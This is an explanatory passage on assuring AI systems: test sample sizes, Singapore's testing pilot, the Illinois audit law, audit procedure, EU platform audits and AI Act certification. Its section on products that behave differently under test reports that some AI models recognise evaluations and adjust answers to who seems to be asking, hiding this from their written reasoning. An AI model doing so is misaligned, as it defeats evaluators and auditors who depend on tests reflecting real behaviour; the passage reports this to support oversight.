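With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the 3,000 cases provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. As a rough guide, finding no failures then rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 65. Running the same question 3,000 times would be worse, since it would show only how the chatbot answers that question.

No correction to *n* can account for a change in use, because the formula describes only the population from which the tester drew the cases. Suppose a bank tests its chatbot on questions about opening hours and card fees, then connects it to customers' accounts. The 3,000 clean results are still true of the old questions but provide almost no evidence about the new ones. The formula also doesn't apply to attackers, because they do not pick questions at random. If one wording in a million reveals private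 data, someone who finds it can use it every time and post it online. The tester therefore needs specialists who deliberately search for weaknesses, and should report their findings separately from the failure rate.

### What happened when Singapore tried it

In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started a pilot to see how outside testers would handle real applications. It matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Each application had to be live or intended to go live, and the testers examined the whole application, not just the model. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff, and five served customers or the public. The 17 applications included an airport's virtual assistant, a tool for screening job candidates and a program that summarises medical reports.

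The biggest difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 participants, was finding suitable test data. Historical records were scarce or lacked correct answers, and ready-made benchmarks seldom fitted the task. Five participants had trouble with technical access or slow systems, and five with confidentiality. Others could not see enough of the application's inner steps or get enough time from experts. Three had trouble repeating their own results.

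Better access can help testers find the cause of an error. Softserve had such access when it tested Changi General Hospital's program, which reads medical reports, extracts the key facts and recommends when a patient should return for a check. Softserve first compared the final summary with an expert's. It then checked the extracted facts separately and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see whether the recommendation followed. If the program recommends the wrong date, these extra checks can show whether it misread the report or misapplied the guideline. They also used ordinary code, so Softserve relied less on an AI judge.

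Deciding what to test took so long that little time remained for testing. Most testers used a few hundred cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. A few hundred cases without a failure can rule out a failure rate of a few per cent, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000. Two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, so large tests are possible when software can generate and grade the cases.

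The pilot is good evidence of how hard the work is, but not of how safe the applications were. The organisers chose not to see the test results, participation was voluntary, and the organisations under test chose which risks mattered. This arrangement probably persuaded more firms to take part, but it would work poorly for compliance testing because a firm could leave out the risk it was most likely to fail on.

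The Global AI Assurance Sandbox began as a pilot and became a permanent programme in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The programme does not grant regulatory approval.

### Products that behave differently under test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently. American regulators used to judge a car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a published sequence of speeds. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on the road as well.

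Thompson and colleagues fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them around California, and one of them to Seattle and back. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so ordinary driving conditions did not adequately explain the Volkswagens' emissions.

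This did not yet prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and offered a software update. California's Air Resources Board tested updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. Its engineers then changed the laboratory routine, repeating one part of the standard sequence, and saw emissions rise as the test went on. The regulators refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software detected the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation that month, the software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. On the road it weakened the emission controls, and pollution rose to as much as 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

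The agency promptly told carmakers that it would add tests under driving conditions it would not announce in advance. From September 2017 the European Union required new models to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test, a change it had begun preparing before the scandal. The road test initially allowed emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and its results count only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and speed, so a manufacturer can still tune a car to those ranges. But a drive through traffic is much harder for software to recognise than a fixed sequence on rollers.

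Some current AI models show signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (its published account of the model's testing and risks) reported more such signs, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). A model may pick up this ability in training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect emissions tests. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better during it, but there is some evidence that models adjust to their audience. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) describes how researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company, though the effects were small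 on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the adjustment harder to detect.

A passed test is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe system would have failed it. As an invented example, suppose half of all systems of some kind are unsafe, and safe ones pass 95 per cent of the time. If unsafe ones pass only 10 per cent of the time, a system that passes is about 90 per cent likely to be safe. If unsafe ones can recognise the test and pass 80 per cent of the time, that figure falls to about 54 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before the test. The chance that a failing system is unsafe falls less, from about 95 to 80 per cent. Auditors should therefore trust a bad result more than a good one from a system that may recognise the test.

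Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real use does not help anyone anticipate a problem. He is right that logs come too late to prevent a first disaster, so testers still need constructed cases. But the West Virginia engineers measured the same cars in ordinary use and found a gap that the laboratory results could not explain, without needing to anticipate Volkswagen's cheating. An AI auditor can do the same with logs or undercover users. If a chatbot refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests in the test but 90 per cent of comparable requests from the public, the auditor should judge it by its 90 per cent refusal rate in public use.

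## Auditing a company's safety practices

A refusal rate describes only the product. To find out whether anyone at the company looked at the rate before release, and whether that person could have stopped the launch, an auditor has to examine the company's policies, its records of past decisions and the people who made them.

### The Illinois law

The Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. California and New York already had similar laws, and the yearly audit is Illinois's most notable addition, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

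The revenue threshold of $500 million includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The computing threshold includes the original training run and any later training of the model. A start-up with revenue of $400 million that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model, but does not have to be audited.

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which obliges a developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reviews safeguards before release, and how it protects the model's weights. Section 10 also requires the developer to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Because the developer decides how much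 testing to promise under each subject, Section 10 supplies only part of the outside minimum that an auditor needs when those promises are weak.

The Act limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The audit would therefore not cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people one at a time. It would also not cover the duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because they appear in other sections of the Act. A careful auditor should still notice late reports, since the framework has to describe how the developer responds to incidents.

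The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted specialists in the safety of such models. An accountancy firm could therefore qualify with the help of subcontractors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the fee, which may not depend on the audit's result.

Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish the report and breaking the developer's own framework. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a basic audit of a leading developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more. A developer that skipped its first thorough audit might therefore save as much as it risked in fines. The maximum first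 fine is also only 0.2 per cent of the smallest covered company's revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

Although an unfavourable report is not itself a violation, every lapse it describes could become evidence that the developer broke its framework, so developers have good reason to argue over the wording.

### From engagement letter to published report

No developer has yet been through an Illinois audit, but the Act, ordinary financial auditing and the process that Brundage and colleagues recommend together show roughly how one would run. For example, a hypothetical developer might promise in its framework that a safety committee will review the test results before every release, and that nobody can copy a model's weights without approval from two managers.

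The *engagement letter* is the contract that sets the period under audit, the criteria, the auditor's access, the confidentiality terms and the fee. A developer can most easily limit damaging findings by narrowing the audit's scope. If the letter covers only the public chatbot, the auditor may never see an internal research model with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep the right to widen their inquiry as problems emerge.

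The auditor next asks for the committee's minutes, test logs, incident reports, an organisation chart and a list of every model in training or use. The auditor should check this list against records the developer did not write for the audit, such as those of computing use. If the listed models account for only two-thirds of the computing power used, the auditor should ask about the rest.

Interviews can reveal where practice departs from policy. An auditor will learn more by asking interviewees to describe the last time a test went badly than by asking whether they follow the release procedure, which encourages them to say yes. The auditor can then compare several people's accounts with the minutes. The Illinois report must assess how the developer appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for compliance. Colleagues will know whether the head of safety has ever delayed a launch,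 which an organisation chart does not show.

The auditor then samples decisions. Suppose the developer released 40 models and major updates during the year, and the committee never reviewed 4 of them. The chance that a random sample of 12 releases contains none of those 4 is:

- (28 × 27 × 26 × 25) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.22

A random sample of 20 releases cuts the chance of including none that the committee missed to about 0.05. But if the committee missed only one release, the sample has an even chance of leaving it out, and that release could be the most dangerous model of the year. The auditor should therefore examine the riskiest releases as well as the random sample, and should not let the developer choose either group.

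An *internal control* is a routine or device that prevents or catches a breach, such as a rule that two managers must approve any copying of model weights. The auditor could ask an engineer to try to copy the weights with only one approval. If the system blocks the attempt, the control worked that day. To learn whether it worked all year, the auditor needs the year's log of copies and the approvals for each.

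The developer then sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors. If the auditor writes that nobody reviewed the March release and the developer finds the minutes in the wrong folder, the auditor should confirm that the minutes date from March and then change the text. A request to replace "did not review" with "is strengthening its review process" is an attempt to soften a finding. Brundage and colleagues recommend documenting the company's responses and, where appropriate, including them in the final record. The Act has no rules for this stage, so the engagement letter should set them. If the developer fixes a fault before publication, the report should still mention the fault, because it existed during the audit period.

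Under the Act, the final report must describe:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, in detail
- the people involved in the audit and any conflicts of interest
- the method and the kind of information reviewed

The lead auditor signs the audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer chooses what to redact. It may redact material to protect such things as trade secrets and security, and must explain the redactions as far as secrecy allows.

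Even officials who ask for access are entitled only to a version "with redactions". This is a serious weakness, because the Attorney General may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most important evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators, and having the auditor confirm that any public summary is fair. Illinois does not require this confirmation, so the developer can write the version that most people will read, although the Act forbids materially misleading statements about compliance.

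### Access to confidential evidence

The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removing documents.

Companies already handle similar confidentiality problems during mergers. A buyer's "clean team" reads the seller's secrets in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer can give auditors monitored laptops, or divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. The auditor's private test questions also need protection, because a developer that sees them can train the model to answer them.

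OpenMined's PySyft is a software framework that attempts to protect both sides of an audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it on chips with a sealed computing area, but only with small AI systems that were not in commercial use.

Restrictions on notes and copies conflict with another of their recommendations, that a second auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps. An auditor who takes no records away also cannot easily defend a finding a year later. One compromise would be to store the evidence under seal at the developer's premises while the auditor keeps an index and a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change to it.

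If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, meaning that they should assume the evidence was unfavourable. Financial auditors can also respond through the type of opinion they give:

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | There is enough evidence and no material breach | The committee reviewed every sampled release |
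| Qualified | A material breach or gap in the evidence affects a limited area | One product team kept no record of its reviews |
| Adverse | Material breaches affect most of the subject | Managers routinely released models without review |
| Disclaimer | There is too little evidence for any opinion | The company withheld all the committee's minutes |

The Illinois Act does not require any of these forms. An auditor could comply with its wording by writing several paragraphs of description without giving a clear yes or no.

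### What "generally accepted auditing standards" leaves open

American accountants use this phrase for their rules on auditing financial statements. Some of those rules, such as the duties to plan the work, stay independent and document the evidence, transfer well to AI. But the Act does not define the phrase, and the accountants' rules leave several questions about AI unanswered.

Audits differ in how confident the auditor must be. Accountants distinguish *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, from *limited assurance*, which often means reporting only that the auditor found nothing to suggest a breach. An auditor who spent three weeks reading documents and one who spent six months testing controls could both say they had performed an independent audit.

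Auditors must also decide which failures matter. In company accounts, an error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on them, and auditors often start from a percentage of profit. There is no comparable scale for a skipped safety review. If the committee reviewed 39 of 40 releases, the developer complied 97.5 per cent of the time, but few people would call that substantial compliance if the unreviewed release was its most dangerous model. The Act relies on the words "substantially" and "material" without defining either.

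The Act also does not specify whether the auditor must test a model. A developer may promise in its framework that a safeguard blocks requests for help with weapons. An auditor could check that staff tested the safeguard and filed the results, or could independently try to bypass the safeguard. The second approach costs more but is much more likely to expose flaws in the staff's test.

The clause also refers to "best practices", which might include newer standards such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1. That standard covers evaluators' independence, access and freedom to choose their methods, among other things. ISAE 3000, a standard used by accountants, is another candidate. But the Act doesn't make any official responsible for choosing between them. Unless that changes, the first auditors and their clients will largely decide which standard to use.

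### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to answer the question about confidence.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of several versions of one system from outside; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true |
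| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff, decisions and relevant internal messages | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
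| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections | Nobody has an entirely unknown way to cheat |

At level one, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level two, the auditor could add that the company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and that staff followed the release procedure for this launch. An auditor at either level could not rule out that the company had a secret model in another data centre.

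When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level-one audits. They expected level two to become practical by mid-2026 if developers and auditors agreed on methods and on ways to protect secrets. The Illinois Act's wide access and detailed assessment of controls point towards level two, but the Act does not require it.

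The main obstacle to the top two levels is that an auditor can check every document the company provides and still not know what is missing. An employee could switch off a safeguard in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a hidden model, auditors would need to account for nearly all the company's computing power and match it to declared work, which is technically difficult. Level four would also need logs that the company cannot alter and chips that can generate proof of what they ran.

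Continuous monitoring is another unsolved problem, and each new form of access to the company is another way its secrets could leak. Brundage and colleagues thought level three would be possible by early 2027 and level four by late 2027 if serious investment began soon, though they said both dates were uncertain. The dates look optimistic given how small the PySyft trials were.

The levels are a clear improvement on the word "audited" alone, but they grade the auditor's effort and access, which may not match the accuracy of the audit. Two level-two teams could examine the same company and disagree. Brundage and colleagues recommend measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Until someone does, a higher level is only a plausible sign of a more reliable report.

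### A procedure tried on two real systems

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University describe an examination in enough detail for others to follow. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, they call it "assurance" and use "audit" only for narrower checks of results. The examination covers one AI system, including the organisation's decisions about it. This is a narrower scope than that of an Illinois audit, but many of the methods are the same.

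The examiner first identifies the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of affected communities. A chart shows how responsible each role is for each stage of the work, from deciding whether AI is needed to monitoring it in use. The examiner interviews these people and collects data, code and documents, then uses a scoring grid to rate the process and the results separately at each stage, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

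The final report gives one of four grades. The lowest, much like an accountant's disclaimer of opinion, means that the examiner had inadequate access. The other three range from failing to meet basic expectations to complying with best practice.

The team tried the procedure on a tool that labelled business documents at a large private firm, and on one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people at the firm and seven at the agency, for one to two hours each. They also asked six experts in auditing and related work what they thought of the procedure.

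The interviews revealed faults that a test of either model could have missed. The firm built its tool partly because managers wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. At one of the organisations, the developers did not adequately consult the intended users and ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The organisation never deployed the system. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

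The pilots also ran into practical difficulties. Staff had left both projects, and some who remained could not recall early decisions. A user at the housing agency struggled with questions far outside their job. Some of the experts worried that different examiners would judge the same facts differently, and one thought the procedure was less suitable for general-purpose AI. Another could not imagine any of their previous employers volunteering for an outside examination.

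This is encouraging evidence for careful interviewing but weak evidence for the procedure as a whole. The team collected no data, model results or project documents in either pilot, so half of the scoring grid went largely untested. They had also drafted the grid after interviewing staff about the first tool, so the first pilot partly tested it on the material that had shaped it. Members of the team ran both pilots and did not compare the procedure with any other. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. The accountancy firm PwC, which could profit from such work, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the study.

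### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest working precedent for a compulsory yearly audit of a technology company's risk management. Article 37 requires this audit of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. It now also covers ChatGPT, which the European Commission added to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

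EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The figures in the table come from two articles in KPMG's magazine Compact, *From regulation to reality* and *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms with published reports | 19 | 21 |
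| Overall opinion negative | 18 | 19 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the first round, every platform except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion, meaning one that was either qualified or adverse. In the second, Stripchat received a positive opinion and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. The overall opinions look much worse than the results for single duties because one failed duty can make a platform's overall opinion negative. Since nearly every platform fails, the overall opinion does not help a reader tell careful platforms from careless ones.

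KPMG (2026) describes a steady improvement between rounds. Platforms may well have improved, but the three percentages add up to 100 in both years, so they seem to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Replacing a negative conclusion with a disclaimer would therefore make the figures look better even if the platform had not changed.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights or public health. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising contributed to these risks. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not provide it.

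If an auditor reaches a conclusion that is negative or has comments, it recommends changes and, where applicable, a timetable for making them, as Google explains in its report on carrying out such recommendations. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's continuing investigation and the unsettled meaning of the law. X then hired another auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

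BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. In many cases, the group advises auditors to withhold a conclusion on any duty that the Commission is investigating. In the first round, auditors did this for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They say the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them, and cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows such disclaimers.

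The auditors are right that nobody should give a confident opinion on partial evidence, but this argument does not cover everything FTI found. If a platform cannot produce an assessment that it says exists, nothing in the Commission's files will make the platform's records complete. An auditor could report that the platform did not produce the assessment and leave the legal conclusion open.

Researchers also object to how the auditors reached their favourable conclusions. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises gaps in coverage and auditors' reluctance to interpret the law or examine systemic risks in substance. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented their procedures. For example, a platform must assess its risks before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com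 and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this. They did not say whether any particular launch should have triggered an assessment, a judgement that would have required them to decide what "critical" means.

The published reports are also hard to use. The second-round report from X (2025) runs to 86 pages, with the test procedures in an appendix. The third round appeared in late 2026, and Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand" in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, built an AI search tool to help people read them. The tool cannot supply details that the reports leave out, however, and Albert notes that researchers have repeatedly struggled to work out what evidence the auditors relied on.

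The Commission has meanwhile enforced the law through its own investigations. According to Scott (2026), in *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*, its fines under the Act total €870 million, and AliExpress and Temu account for 86 per cent of that. The fines rest on the Commission's own legal findings, although audits can add to the background evidence. When the Commission fined X €120 million over transparency in December 2025, the investigation into the systemic risks that FTI had criticised was still open.

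Illinois auditors could face the same choice if the Attorney General starts investigating a developer during an audit. The Act makes no exception for matters under investigation, so a report that left them out would not fully describe the developer's compliance. But the Act does not forbid a disclaimer, and a cautious auditor could cite the European firms' guidance as a reason to write one.

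## Certification before sale

An Illinois audit covers a year in which the developer was already using or selling its models. Under the EU AI Act, the main check on a high-risk system is a conformity assessment, which the system must pass before the provider can put it on the market. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy.

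### Which systems need an outside examiner

Jacobs and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists fields such as hiring, education and biometrics, or because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs third-party assessment under other EU law. A listed use is exempt if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs to a standard layout would probably be exempt, but one that ranks them would not.

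| System | Procedure | Who concludes that it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III | Annex VI, "internal control" | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometrics | Annex VII | A notified body |
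| AI in medical devices, lifts and other products listed in Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body |
| AI in cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery (Section B of Annex I) | None under the AI Act; sector rules are to absorb the requirements | Whoever approves the product under those rules |

For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

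Under Annex VI, as reproduced in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system. If the maker of a hiring tool finds that the tool selects women at 73 per cent of the rate for men, the maker decides whether that is acceptable. An authority may ask for the documentation later, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the sale.

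Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, criticise how the Act borrows its risk classes from product law. For instance, medical software in the lowest device class needs no assessment by a notified body, so its AI does not count as high-risk on product grounds, however unpredictable the model is.

### A face-recognition system under Annex VII

Suppose a company wants to sell football clubs a program that compares the face of everyone entering a stadium with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, and most of the harmonised standards do not exist yet, so the company must go to a notified body. *Annex VII*, the European Commission's online copy of the legal text, describes two applications. Jacobs and colleagues note that the procedure is largely the same as one already used in EU product law, so experienced certifiers should find it familiar.

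In one application, the company asks a notified body to assess its quality management system. It sends a description of its procedures, a list of every AI system they cover and the technical documentation for each. It also declares in writing that it has not filed the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to try several at once. The body replies with a decision and the reasons for it.

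The other application concerns the stadium program itself and includes its technical documentation. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for the documentation, which notified bodies have to accept. Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the data that the company used for training and testing. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and if the company's own tests are unsatisfactory, it must carry out adequate ones itself. It may examine the trained model and its parameters only if all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Leaving the model until last protects trade secrets, but it also means that the body has to rely on the company's documents for longer.

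Suppose the documentation gives a false match rate of one in a million comparisons. Checking a crowd of 40,000 against a list of 500 banned fans takes 20 million comparisons, so the program would wrongly flag about 20 people at every game. With a list of 5,000 names, it would flag about 200. A good examiner would therefore ask how long the clubs' lists will be and whether the error rate is higher for women, older people or people with darker skin.

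If the program complies, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the provider and the system, and gives the conclusions of the examination and any conditions for the certificate's validity. Here, one condition might be a maximum of 500 names. If the body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the company must retrain the program before applying again.

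Article 44 of the Act limits the certificate to four years for uses in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. The body can renew it after a reassessment, and can suspend or withdraw it if the system stops complying and the provider does not correct the problem in time. The body also periodically audits the provider's quality management and may test the system again. The provider must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance, so an update may need approval before the certificate expires.

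### An AI medical device

The program that finds fractures on X-rays takes the product route. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs to be assessed by a notified body. The same body checks whether the software meets the AI requirements as part of the device assessment. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, stresses that this is one integrated procedure.

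The device rules require the maker to show with clinical evidence that the program performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act adds more detailed requirements for the training data. For example, children might make up 20 per cent of the patients at the hospitals that will use the program but appear in only 2 per cent of its training images. Children's bones have growth plates, which can look like fractures on an X-ray, so the examiner could ask for separate results for children. If these are poor, the maker could retrain the program or limit its intended use to adults.

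Before July 2026, the AI Act's additions to the product route dealt mainly with technical documentation, data and access to the model. The notified body must now also assess the maker's quality management under the AI Act and audit it periodically. The maker can build these requirements into its existing quality system for medical devices.

### How a certifier becomes a notified body

A certifier applies to the *notifying authority* of its member state, the public body that designates and monitors notified bodies. Article 31 of the Act requires the certifier to be independent of the provider and of the provider's competitors, and bars it from consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must also have permanent access to enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI and data. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They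 have two weeks to object if the certifier has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

The certifier must also specify what it wants to assess. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a list of codes for this purpose. To assess the stadium program, a body would need code AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. For the fracture program, it would need AIP 0111, for medical devices, and the same image code. A body with expertise only in lifts therefore cannot use its designation to certify face recognition.

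No official count of the bodies designated for AI seems to be public. Team-NB has said that designation procedures can start only after the EU and the member states adopt implementing rules, which it thought might happen in early 2027. On that timetable, none of its members would have an AI designation at the end of 2026.

Slow national governments caused part of the delay, because a certifier cannot apply until its government has named an authority to receive applications. Member states had until August 2, 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before that date.

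### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union said it did so because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. According to the preamble, keeping the original schedule would have risked significantly increasing compliance costs.

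It also simplified designation. A certifier can submit a single application for designation under both a product law and the AI Act, if the product law provides for this, and the authorities assess the application once. A certifier with designations under several product laws applies only once under the AI Act, and can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

As a temporary measure, a body already notified under a product law may assess AI in products covered by that law before it is designated under the AI Act, if that notification included a check of its independence and competence against four paragraphs of Article 31. It must apply for designation by January 28, 2028.

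This measure may help less than it appears to. One of the four paragraphs concerns staff with knowledge of AI, and a body that received its medical designation years ago may have no record that anyone checked for such staff. The preamble also describes the power as lasting 18 months from July 27, 2026, so it would end about six months before the product duties begin. The article sets a deadline for applying but does not say the power ends on that date. A body still waiting for a decision in February 2028 might not know whether it could issue a certificate.

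The temporary measure covers only regulated products, so it does not help the maker of the stadium program. That company has the earlier deadline and needs a notified body with one of the new biometric codes. If it had also built the general-purpose model behind its program, the Commission's AI Office would generally be responsible for the assessment. But the Commission would delegate the work to a notified body, so the company would still face the shortage.

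Team-NB warns that even August 2028 may be too early for medical devices. If designation starts in early 2027, less than two years will remain to designate the bodies and assess the products. Team-NB also says missing standards will make each assessment more complex, and it predicts bottlenecks and "a failed implementation" if current policies continue. Its members would gain from an easier designation process, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty. But they are right that time is short, because if designation took a year, they would have roughly six months left for the assessments.

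The case against the delay is that it leaves people unprotected for longer than the shortage of certifiers requires. Makers of hiring and education software do not need to wait for notified bodies, and even without accuracy standards they could write technical documentation or tell customers about known weaknesses. The delay also rewards companies that put off preparing and may lead them to expect another.

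The later dates also exempt more systems. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. The stadium company could sell its program to one club in November 2027 and to fifty more in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for systems sold to private customers. The delay therefore looks justified for systems that need a notified body, but much harder to justify for systems that providers assess themselves.

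In health care, campaigners and manufacturers also disagreed about which rules should apply. In *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), the campaign group Health Action International opposed a plan to move medical devices to Section B of Annex I. It said that AI devices would keep their high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". The industry association MedTech Europe supported the move in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. It argued that a company making software to detect cancer must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety, so a separate AI procedure would add no meaningful check.

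The two sets of rules do overlap, as the industry says. For example, an examiner of clinical evidence might well notice that the fracture program performs badly on children. But the integrated procedure already avoids much of the duplication, and the AI Act makes it harder to overlook where the training data came from. MedTech Europe reported that both laws continue to apply, as member states' governments wanted. The Commission must decide by August 2, 2027 which AI duties it can limit because product law gives equal protection.

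The dispute has since moved to a reform of the device rules. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies that sell independent checks, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer such checks could create new risks for patients.

### The queue for medical devices

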